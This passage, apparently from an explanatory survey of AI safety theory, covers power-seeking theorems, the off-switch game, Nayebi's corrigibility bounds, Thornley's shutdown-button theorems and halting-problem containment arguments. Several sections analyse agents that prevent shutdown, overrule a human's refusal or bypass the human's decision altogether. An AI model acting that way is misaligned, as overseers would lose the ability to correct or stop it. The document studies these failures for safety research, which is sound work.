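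The three biases don't combine into a bias towards power, because two of them can conflict. In a draft posted online, Gallow explains that an early choice that leads to more options is part of more possible plans, so one of those plans is more likely to be the best. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow doesn't know which effect is usually stronger. The robot with unreliable steering faced the same conflict, because it had two rooms to aim for and only one off state, but could not be sure of reaching either room.

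### Rankings of power

Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers some of Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts. Tarsney assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes, a finite tree of choices and chance events that leads to them, and an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the money-pump argument for the last assumption and doesn't rely on it. The agent's utilities are random in a broad sense: no outcome is more likely than another to get a given utility, every assignment of utilities is possible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

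In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney compares several meanings of "wider":

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it.
- If one position extends the other in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery it had before by shifting a little probability towards an outcome it likes better, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.
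- If one position extends a relabelled copy of the other in every direction, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but may not.

On this account, survival counts as power, if we idealise a little. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then it has every option the dead agent has, and usually more.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can compare every pair of positions. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets a fair coin toss between the other two. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, has an expected utility of 1 in X and only 4/5 in Y. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, has an expected utility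 of 1/2 in X and 3/5 in Y. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose X if most agents are easy to please and Y if most are hard to please, so we can't tell which is more likely if we know nothing about their goals.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one, so Tarsney thinks the positive results may have little predictive value. The exception is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorems are therefore more informative if we expect an AI to have a good chance of gaining such power, but we may learn little from them if we expect it to have many rivals, so that seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

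### A reply to Thorstad

Krakovna and Kramar's model partly answers the objection about permutations. Thorstad's example works because ordinary moral learning has settled what most people think about robbing old ladies, and nobody expects a small change in upbringing to reverse it. But Krakovna and Kramar only shuffle the rewards of states that the agent has never encountered. Training gave no feedback about those states, so it can't have directly ruled out the shuffled goals. Someone who worries about AI can accept that a well-trained system has good values in familiar situations and still ask what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

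Thorstad would respond that people manage this reasonably well because what they learn in familiar situations carries over. The 2026 paper argues that systems trained on a wider range of situations have less room to generalise badly. Choosing among the remaining goals at random is a poor model of training if that is right, but might be a fair approximation if it is wrong. The theorem assumes an answer to this question, and evidence has to come from trained systems. Tests of whether language models resist shutdown provide more direct evidence than any count of reward functions.

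Tarsney's first two results are a better answer to Dreamland, because their proofs don't rely on permutations. Suppose the robot can enter Dreamland today, or wait and still be free to enter it tomorrow. If waiting has no downside, it keeps every option that entering now would give the robot, and all the others too. Waiting is then at least as good as entering now, whatever the robot wants and however many states we divide Dreamland into. So agents have a reason to avoid irreversible steps.

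This reply works only if the AI loses nothing by waiting, which often won't be true of shutdown. If an operator asks an AI to shut down now, the AI could refuse and then sit idle. But if it cares about doing as the operator asks, being idle after refusing is a different outcome from being off after obeying. Staying on then no longer includes everything that shutting down would offer, so Tarsney's result doesn't apply. Tarsney acknowledges that agents may care about their own actions in this way, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers aren't in that position, because they can train a system to care about obeying a request to shut down, though whether they succeed depends on the training.

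Premise shifting is harder to answer. Someone arguing from these theorems that AI will disempower humanity could use Tarsney's result about absolute power, but would have to add that an AI will have a real chance of gaining such power, that it will lose little by its own standards in trying, and that people will lose power if it succeeds. Tarsney shows with an example that even this last premise can fail. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

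## Does a guarantee survive when its assumptions hold only roughly?

Developers who want an AI to accept shutdown could train it to obey or try to give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of the second approach. According to its main theorem, a robot that is unsure what a person wants does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off. The proof assumes that she always decides correctly and that the robot knows this. Real people and machines satisfy those assumptions only roughly, so we need to know how large the errors can be before the conclusion fails.

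### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot with a single plan. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to approve it or press the off switch. The plan has utility *U* to the human, who knows this value, and shutdown has utility 0. The robot's objective is to maximise her utility, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*.

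| Robot's move | If she would approve | If she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |

In this model, a rational human approves when *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the larger of *U* and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off. The theorem is that no option has higher expected utility than waiting, and that waiting is strictly best if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good.

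Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later illustrated the theorem with a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the numbers. The robot thinks the hotel's utility to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In a second version, the range is −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot should still ask, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

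The guarantee requires the human's answer to depend on what is good for her. If Alice approved 60% of proposals at random, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the first version, and the robot should book without asking. Likewise, the robot has no reason to let itself be switched off at random.

### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, of which the statistician I. J. Good published a well-known version in 1967. Suppose you have to choose an action, and you can first learn for free which of several possibilities is true. You could ignore the news and take the action that looks best now. Averaged over everything you might learn, that action's expected utility is the same as before. But if the news makes some other action look better, you can switch and gain. In symbols, if *p*(*E*)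 is the probability of learning *E*,

Σ *p*(*E*) × max EU(action given *E*) ≥ max EU(action)

where EU is expected utility, the sum is over everything you might learn, and each maximum is over your available actions.

Good's theorem also assumes that you maximise expected utility, that you are certain you will update your probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule, and that learning changes neither your options nor what you value. The act of learning must not itself lower your utility either. In the second hotel example, asking has an advantage of only 0.5, so if the interruption lowers Alice's utility by more than that, the robot should book the room without asking.

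### When the robot misreads the answer

Suppose that the robot gets Alice's answer wrong with probability *e*, whichever answer she means to give, and then does what it thinks she said. The line might be bad, or Alice might say yes to be polite. In the first hotel example, the robot books a hotel she likes with probability 0.6(1 − *e*) and one she dislikes with probability 0.4*e*. The hotels she dislikes are worth −20 on average, so asking is worth

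0.6(1 − *e*) × 30 − 0.4*e* × 20 = 18 − 26*e*

This is more than 10, the value of booking without asking, as long as *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%. In the second example, the same calculation gives

0.9(1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1*e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

which is more than 40 only if *e* is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth gives the 1.2% figure for the second example.

A robot that misreads one answer in twenty should therefore ask about the first hotel but book the second without asking. The same theorem covers both cases when there are no errors, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether its conclusion still holds when the robot makes some errors, because that depends on the numbers in each case.

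Let *G* be the plan's average gain, counting harmful outcomes as 0, and let *L* be its average loss, counting helpful outcomes as 0. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, and asking is worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, so asking is better when *e* is less than *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the first example *G* is 18 and *L* is 8, and in the second *G* is 40.5 and *L* is only 0.5. Asking can be better than acting even with frequent errors if possible harm is a large share of what is at stake.

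A confident robot can therefore still have a robust reason to ask. Suppose it assigns a 99% chance to a plan gaining 10 and a 1% chance to it losing 500. Then *G* is 9.9 and *L* is 5, so asking is better than acting up to an error rate of about 34%. This is reassuring about rare disasters only if the robot accounts for them. If it leaves out the 1% chance, *L* is 0 and it has no reason to ask.

If the robot's beliefs make asking strictly best, asking remains best when the error rate is small enough. But no single error rate above zero is small enough for all such beliefs. If the hotel's utility could be anything from −1 to 99, the limit falls to about 0.01%, and it approaches zero as the possible loss shrinks. A designer therefore needs to know both the error rate and the robot's beliefs to tell whether the guarantee still holds.

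### Which mistakes people make

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at high and low stakes. Suppose instead that the robot hears perfectly, but Alice answers by tossing a coin whenever the second hotel's utility to her is between −5 and 5. Her answer is then wrong 5% of the time, about four times the 1.2% limit. But all her mistakes are about hotels that hardly matter to her, so asking is still worth 40.375 and the robot should ask.

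Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. At one setting of their model, she blocks a plan worth 1 about 27% of the time but a plan worth 5 less than 1% of the time. They assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and prove that waiting beats the robot's next best option by

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

Here *S* measures how steeply, on average, her chance of approving rises with *U*, and *C* is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait if it is unsure enough and her choices follow her interests closely enough. The paper's example of a robot that should not wait is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should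 do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular pattern. For any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Replacing a false assumption with a few quantities that someone could estimate is often more useful than defending the assumption.

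Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against trying to avoid the problem by making the robot very unsure about everything. In their simulations, the robot does the most good when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. More uncertainty gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from.

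### Listening without obeying

If the error rate in the second hotel example is 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, slightly less than booking. Yet all of Good's assumptions hold, so information should not make the robot worse off. Neth answers that deferring is not the same as learning, because a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway.

The robot would want that option. After hearing "no", it thinks there is only about a 16% chance that Alice likes the hotel. But she gains 45 on average if she likes it and loses 5 if she doesn't, so booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8. The robot would book whatever it heard, so listening and not listening are both worth exactly 40. Good's theorem still holds for this robot, but it no longer protects the off switch.

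One of Neth's referees objected that a robot shouldn't defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that the robot is being rational given its beliefs, and that this is fine if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If people's answers can mislead, the robot's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs may be just as hard to specify. Suppose Alice loathes hotels of this kind, and the robot's range of −10 to 90 is a bad guess. The robot will overrule her "no" because of that guess. Neth also borrows a more serious case from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

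*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's similar finding that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about a person's rationality or values can resist correction, even though its designers built it to be uncertain and cooperative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

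### Robots that do not reason as Good assumed

Another of Neth's objections to relying on Good's theorem is that an AI may not maximise expected utility. Designers might want to build cautious agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some decision theories do. Such agents sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Some agents that avoid options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities also refuse free information at times.

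Second, the robot may not be certain that it will update correctly. Updating by conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. Even a robot with plenty of computing power is a physical object that can malfunction, and a sophisticated one would know this. Neth reports that if an agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly, it should turn down free information in at least one situation.

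Both objections apply to Good's theorem, but they have less force against the original off-switch theorem than they seem to. If Alice is always right and the robot does what she says, asking her is at least as good as booking the hotel, whatever the hotel's utility turns out to be. This holds without averaging over the possible utilities, so the robot need not maximise expected utility. It doesn't have to update its beliefs either, because it just carries out her answer. It only needs to avoid any option that can be worse than another and is never better.

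The objections apply again once Alice can be wrong or the robot can reconsider after hearing her. But some failures to defer are less worrying than others. For example, if there is any chance of misreading Alice, a robot that cares only about the worst case will switch itself off instead of asking her or booking the hotel.

Neth gives two replies to the objection that an AI will still defer nearly all the time. One failure could be irreversible, and people send misleading signals about what they want too often for us to assume that failures will be rare. The second reply is an empirical claim, and the hotel examples show that we cannot settle it by counting misleading signals alone. We would also need to know what was at stake in each case and what the AI believed about it.

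### A rational human who cannot see everything

So far, Alice has answered wrongly because of noise or indecision. A person who reasons perfectly can also choose wrongly because she doesn't know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a human and an AI assistant who want exactly the same outcomes but have different information.

In their main example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be "legacy" code, made for version 1.0, or "modern" code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

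| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives 0. Suppose the assistant always asks first. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. Together they get 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which yields (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does better, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

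The reason is clear from the legacy code alone. When the assistant always asks, she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Both decisions are wrong, although she reasons correctly each time. When the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from the question that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can still always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the human lacks, even if she doesn't know everything herself. The same is true if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, if the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" before asking, she would always decide correctly, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

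Narrowing the gap in knowledge can make the assistant defer less. In a variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the two types of code are compatible with different versions. If the woman can see only the first digit, the best assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff is 4/3. Her extra information helps both of them, but they can use it fully only if the assistant stops asking about that type. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the assistant defer less.

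It isn't obvious that bypassing the human is a problem, since the assistant does so only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, so a policy that maximises it may not be best for her. They acknowledge that their results cover only one-round games in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff and both sides play optimally, and that they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. The examples still refute the general claim that a helpful AI will always defer to a rational human.

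### A guarantee with error terms

Neth thinks anyone who wants to prove that AI will be safe faces a dilemma. We can prove a lot from strong assumptions, but about agents that may never exist, and weaker assumptions cover more agents but let us prove little about them. One way to make progress is to build the errors in the assumptions into the theorem. Such a theorem bounds how often the conclusion can fail when the assumptions are off by a given amount, whereas an exact guarantee applies only when they hold. The bridge premise then becomes a claim that some measured error is small enough.

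Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves both kinds of theorem. "Corrigible" is the field's word for systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Nayebi's assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

Each weight is smaller than the one before, and the gaps are large enough that doing the task better can never make up for acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects.

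In the exact version of the theorem, the best policy for one round is always to wait for approval. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this approach does not require the AI to be uncertain about human preferences. It also works however irrational the human is and whatever each side can see, so it covers cases like the file-deletion game. This is because the first score, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, has a large enough weight to override everything else. Nayebi makes deference a goal in itself, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived it from a wish to help.

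An assistant that always defers to a careless human may not benefit her. In one of Nayebi's examples, every plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant is perfectly corrigible, and the human ends up with −2. To prove that she won't be worse off on average, Nayebi also assumes that she refuses whenever shutdown looks better to her and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

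The approximate version allows for two kinds of error. The model error is the largest difference, over every possible history of the game, between the total score that the assistant has learned and the true one. The planning error is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the highest expected true score that any policy could achieve. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes an irreversible effect is then at most

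*K* × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where *K* depends on the gaps between the weights.

For example, suppose the five weights are 15, 10, 6, 4 and 1, the task score runs from −1 to 1, and any irreversible effect lowers the fourth score by a full point. Nayebi's formula then gives *K* = 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.75. If both errors are 0.02, the probability of failure is at most 0.75 × (0.02 + 0.08) = 7.5%. Halving both errors halves this bound, which makes the result more useful than a guarantee that covers only a perfect assistant.

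But the bound is very sensitive to the worst-case error. With these weights, the total score can range from −36 to 22. If the learned score is off by 1 in a single possible history, the bound on the failure probability is at least 0.75 × 4 = 3, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorems need the worst-case error. Suppose there are a million equally likely histories, and the learned score is perfect in all but one, where it is off by 1. The mean-squared error is one in a million, while the worst-case error is 1. A small average error can be misleading because an assistant that searches for a high score may steer towards the history in which the learned score is too high.

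### More than one round

Real assistants take many actions, and Nayebi extends the approximate guarantee to games with many rounds. A discount factor γ determines how much the assistant cares about later rounds, as in the power-seeking theorems. The proof must show that a safety failure now is never worth committing for the sake of what comes later. It does so by requiring three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to be larger than

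2*M*γ/(1 − γ)

where *M* is the largest possible size of one round's total score.

Nayebi notes in an appendix that once γ reaches 1/2, raising the top weight alone can't make the first margin meet this condition, and suggests limiting the size of rewards to tighten the estimate. The condition as stated is stricter and requires γ to be below 1/10. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the required gaps between the weights make *M* more than 4.5 times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1. The assistant would have to value rewards in the next round less than a tenth as much as rewards in the current one, whereas reinforcement learning researchers commonly use discount factors close to 1.

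A low γ causes a different problem. The bound on failure includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. If γ is 0.05, this factor is 21 for two rounds and about 540 billion for ten, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful. With γ close to 1, the factor would be moderate, but then the margins are too small. A better proof might avoid this conflict, but for now the theorem is of little use for long tasks, even to a developer who has measured the errors.

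The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is weaker still. Nayebi writes that it is non-trivial when the worst safe outcome is worth at least as much as the best possible result of a single round. No round can be worth more than that, so every safe outcome would have to be worth exactly that much, and the formula then allows no error.

### Has anyone measured the errors?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either error in a large language model. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" and proposes stand-ins for the five scores. For instance, developers could judge deference by the probability the model gives to a token that makes it stop, and truthfulness by its accuracy on factual questions. The paper doesn't report how far any stand-in is from the true score. In the more cautious version published in February 2026, Nayebi writes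 that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and describes learning and estimating the scores as a natural next step.

Measuring the errors would be hard even with a large budget. To find the model error, we need the largest difference between the true score and the learned score over every possible history. Tests on a sample of histories can show that this difference is large, but not that it is small. To find the planning error, we also need the true score, along with an upper bound on how well the best possible policy could do.

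Researchers have tested other proposals by observing behaviour. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to change an AI's goal so that the AI accepts updates, and tests it in two small grid worlds and on three large language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. In the language model tests, the researchers stated the goal in the prompt, and a fourth model judged whether the outputs showed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The transformed goal prevented attempts to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. These results are direct evidence of how those models respond to such prompts, but they don't measure either of the errors in Nayebi's theorems.

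## What do impossibility theorems about agents rule out?

Nayebi's theorems are positive results, showing that an assistant with the right goals and small enough errors will leave its off switch alone. Other theorems are negative, showing that no agent, or no method, satisfies every condition on a list. What a negative theorem rules out in practice depends on whether we need all of those conditions, even when its title suggests that nobody can contain a powerful AI or verify that it is safe.

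### Lists that nothing can satisfy

A theorem that Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in the 1820s implies that no flat map of the Earth can show both angles and relative areas correctly. The Mercator projection preserves angles, which suited sailors, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Other projections preserve areas but distort shapes. Mapmakers kept making maps, but they stopped looking for a perfect projection and chose one to fit each map's purpose.

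An impossibility theorem about agents shows that no agent can satisfy a set of conditions, say A, B and C, together. Every real agent therefore violates at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which. To conclude that nobody can build a safe agent, we need the further premise that a safe agent would have to satisfy all three.

Some impossibility theorems show that no single method can check every system. This doesn't imply that there is a system no method can check. For a yes-or-no question about one particular program, there is always a method that gives the right answer, because either the method that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct. We may not know enough about the program to tell which, but the theorem doesn't show that we can't find out.

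### Three theorems about a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some useful systems already do this. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them. The theorems are about agents that know about the button and can interfere with it.

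In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which might be 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead when it works out what an action would lead to.
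3. Other things being equal, it doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided among things it is indifferent between.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Such an agent will always try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will always try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The main idea is that an agent that prefers to stay on also prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% chance, and has no preference against the means of raising that chance.

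An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result. The second theorem limits how often a useful agent can lack such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what else is available. In Thornley's example, an agent runs for a short or a long time before shutdown and discovers between 0 and 5 facts either way. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to both. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one of the runs and has a reason to interfere if the button determines which it gets.

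The third theorem, unlike the earlier ones, is about agents that would have to give something up to interfere with the button. It keeps the assumptions of the second and adds that the agent's ranking depends only on how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed. If the agent is patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later, it will also, in some cases, give up something now to prevent or cause a later press, and more patient agents will give up more. For example, suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down after today's work and idling for a day first. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down, so it will spend all of today preventing the shutdown if that works.

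### Choosing which condition to drop

Thornley uses the theorems to guide the design of agents. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. So for each condition, we can ask whether a useful agent could violate it, and whether violating it would help prevent interference. *The shutdown problem* finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

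An agent that never thought ahead, or didn't want better chances of getting what it prefers, would hardly be useful. An agent with intransitive preferences might be, but it is hard to see how those preferences would keep it from interfering with the shutdown button. Impatience would help, and developers could encourage it by rewarding early results more than late ones, but an impatient agent is less useful for long tasks. Nayebi's guarantee for games with many rounds has the same drawback. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting an agent's utility function so that it is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed, which makes its preferences depend on which options are available. Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable.

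Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button is the most obvious approach, but it might fail in two ways. The agent could manipulate the button by many methods, including misleading arguments, threats, a decoy button and help from other agents. If developers trained it against each of these, it might learn to avoid only those methods, and they couldn't easily tell whether it had. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it when the stakes are unusually high.

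Violating a condition also isn't enough to make an agent safe. An agent with circular preferences about fruit violates transitivity, but it may still block its shutdown button. We can use the theorems to decide where to look for a solution, but we then need a separate argument that the solution works.

Thornley later developed the idea of dropping completeness. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four for runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. The second theorem rules out this pattern for agents with complete preferences, but an agent with preferential gaps can have it. Under the first theorem, such an agent then has no reason to interfere.

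It gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone either. Thornley's later work therefore adds a rule against any action that leaves the agent worse off however long it runs, regardless of how the action changes the chances of a short or long run. If the agent would lose today's 50 facts by preventing shutdown, it would have 50 fewer facts whether it shut down early or late, so the rule forbids preventing shutdown.

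Thornley and colleagues have tested part of this proposal on simple agents in grid worlds. The reward for a run shrank each time the agent repeated a running time it had already chosen in the same series. The agents learned to vary their running time at random, as we would expect if they had no preference about it, while still pursuing their goal effectively within each run. This shows that training can produce the intended pattern in very simple agents, but not whether a capable system would learn and keep it.

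### A no-go theorem about superhuman machines

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that under three conditions no superhuman AI can exist. A machine is "superhuman" here if it outperforms a representative human in at least one two-player game, is never outperformed by her in any, and never plays worse than the average person. The conditions are about the human:

- Access: she can read and copy the machine's source code, so she knows its strategy.
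- Rationality: she chooses whatever reply gives her the highest payoff.
- Freedom of the mind: the machine can't clone her brain to predict what she will do.

A revised version, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2022), calls the last condition "Strategic Unpredictability". It also argues that any three of the four assumptions (one of which is that the machine exists) are consistent.

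The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue and the total payoff grows as they continue. In a ten-turn version, if the first player stops on turn *n*, he gets *n* + 1 points and the second player gets *n*. If the second player stops on turn *n*, he gets *n* + 2 and the first player gets *n* − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 11.

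On turn 10, the second player does better by stopping. The first player should therefore stop on turn 9, the second on turn 8, and so on back to turn 1, where one player gets only 2 points and the other gets 1. People in experiments usually continue and earn much more, so a machine that stopped immediately would do worse than the average person. But if the machine continues, a human who knows when it would stop can stop one turn earlier and finish ahead. She also wins when they swap roles and play again.

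This argument works against a machine with a fixed plan, but it can fail if the machine randomises, which Ismail's definitions allow. Suppose the machine continues until its own last turn and then stops with probability 0.6. The human knows this probability but not whether the machine will stop.

- If the machine moves first, she can stop on turn 8 for 10 points, or wait until turn 10 for an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.2. She should wait, and the machine then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.
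- If she moves first, she can stop on turn 9 for 10 points, or continue for an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.2. She should continue, and the machine then averages 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 11 = 11.6.

Over the two games the machine averages 21.2 points and she averages 20.4, even though she has read its strategy and made the best possible reply. For the proof to work, she would also have to foresee the machine's random draws. The revised version redefines "outperform" so that she only needs to have some strategy that would put her ahead. Here, she would win by 6 points to 2 if she stopped at her first opportunity in both games. But she would give up 14.4 points, which isn't rational in Ismail's sense, and on this definition the result no longer depends on her being rational.

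Real contests between people and AI usually don't meet the theorem's conditions. Chess players can meet the access condition by downloading Stockfish's source code, but they can't work out the best reply in their heads, so they fail the rationality condition. People who negotiate with a company's private model don't have access to its strategy. Unpredictability is the easiest condition to satisfy, because a person who can see the machine's prediction of her move can make a different one. Without access, she can't see the prediction, and the machine could gain an advantage from good but imperfect predictions.

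The standard for "superhuman" is also extremely high. A machine that beat everyone at business, war and chess would not meet it if a person with its source code could outscore it in one centipede game. The machine's failure to meet this standard would do little to reassure people who were worried about it.

### From the halting problem to containment

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt on that input. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

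In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this result to harm. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people, so that it harms people exactly when T halts. A checker that could tell whether any given program would harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any other program and includes an operation that harms humans. But the proof requires a machine that would harm people whenever T halted, for every program T, and the ability to simulate programs doesn't imply this. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves cite Turing's observation that a disciplined person with pencil, paper and eraser is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through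 every step of T and still refuse to hurt anyone at the end.

The theorem about checkers is still correct, and we can restate it as a list of four conditions that no checker satisfies together:

1. It never approves a harmful program.
2. It never blocks a harmless one.
3. It always gives an answer.
4. It covers every program.

Dropping any one of the four conditions makes it possible to satisfy the other three, though sometimes in a useless way. For example, a checker that blocks everything violates only the second condition. A more useful checker could approve programs that come with a proof of safety and block all the others. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even in the best case we must accept a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a cautious checker can limit its errors to blocking harmless programs, which engineers can often accept.

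Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. One of their examples is whether a program accepts exactly one password. No method can settle this for every program, but a programmer can easily verify a particular password checker. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but doubt that this could work for superintelligence. They argue that its developers would write it in a language that can express any computation, and that its input would be the state of the world. The language is no obstacle, since a program that prints "hello" in the same language is easy to verify. The range of inputs is a serious practical difficulty, but the halting problem doesn't show that it is insurmountable.

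Their paper compares containment to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. At the time, nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though there is still no general method for finding busy beavers.

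### Building systems that halt

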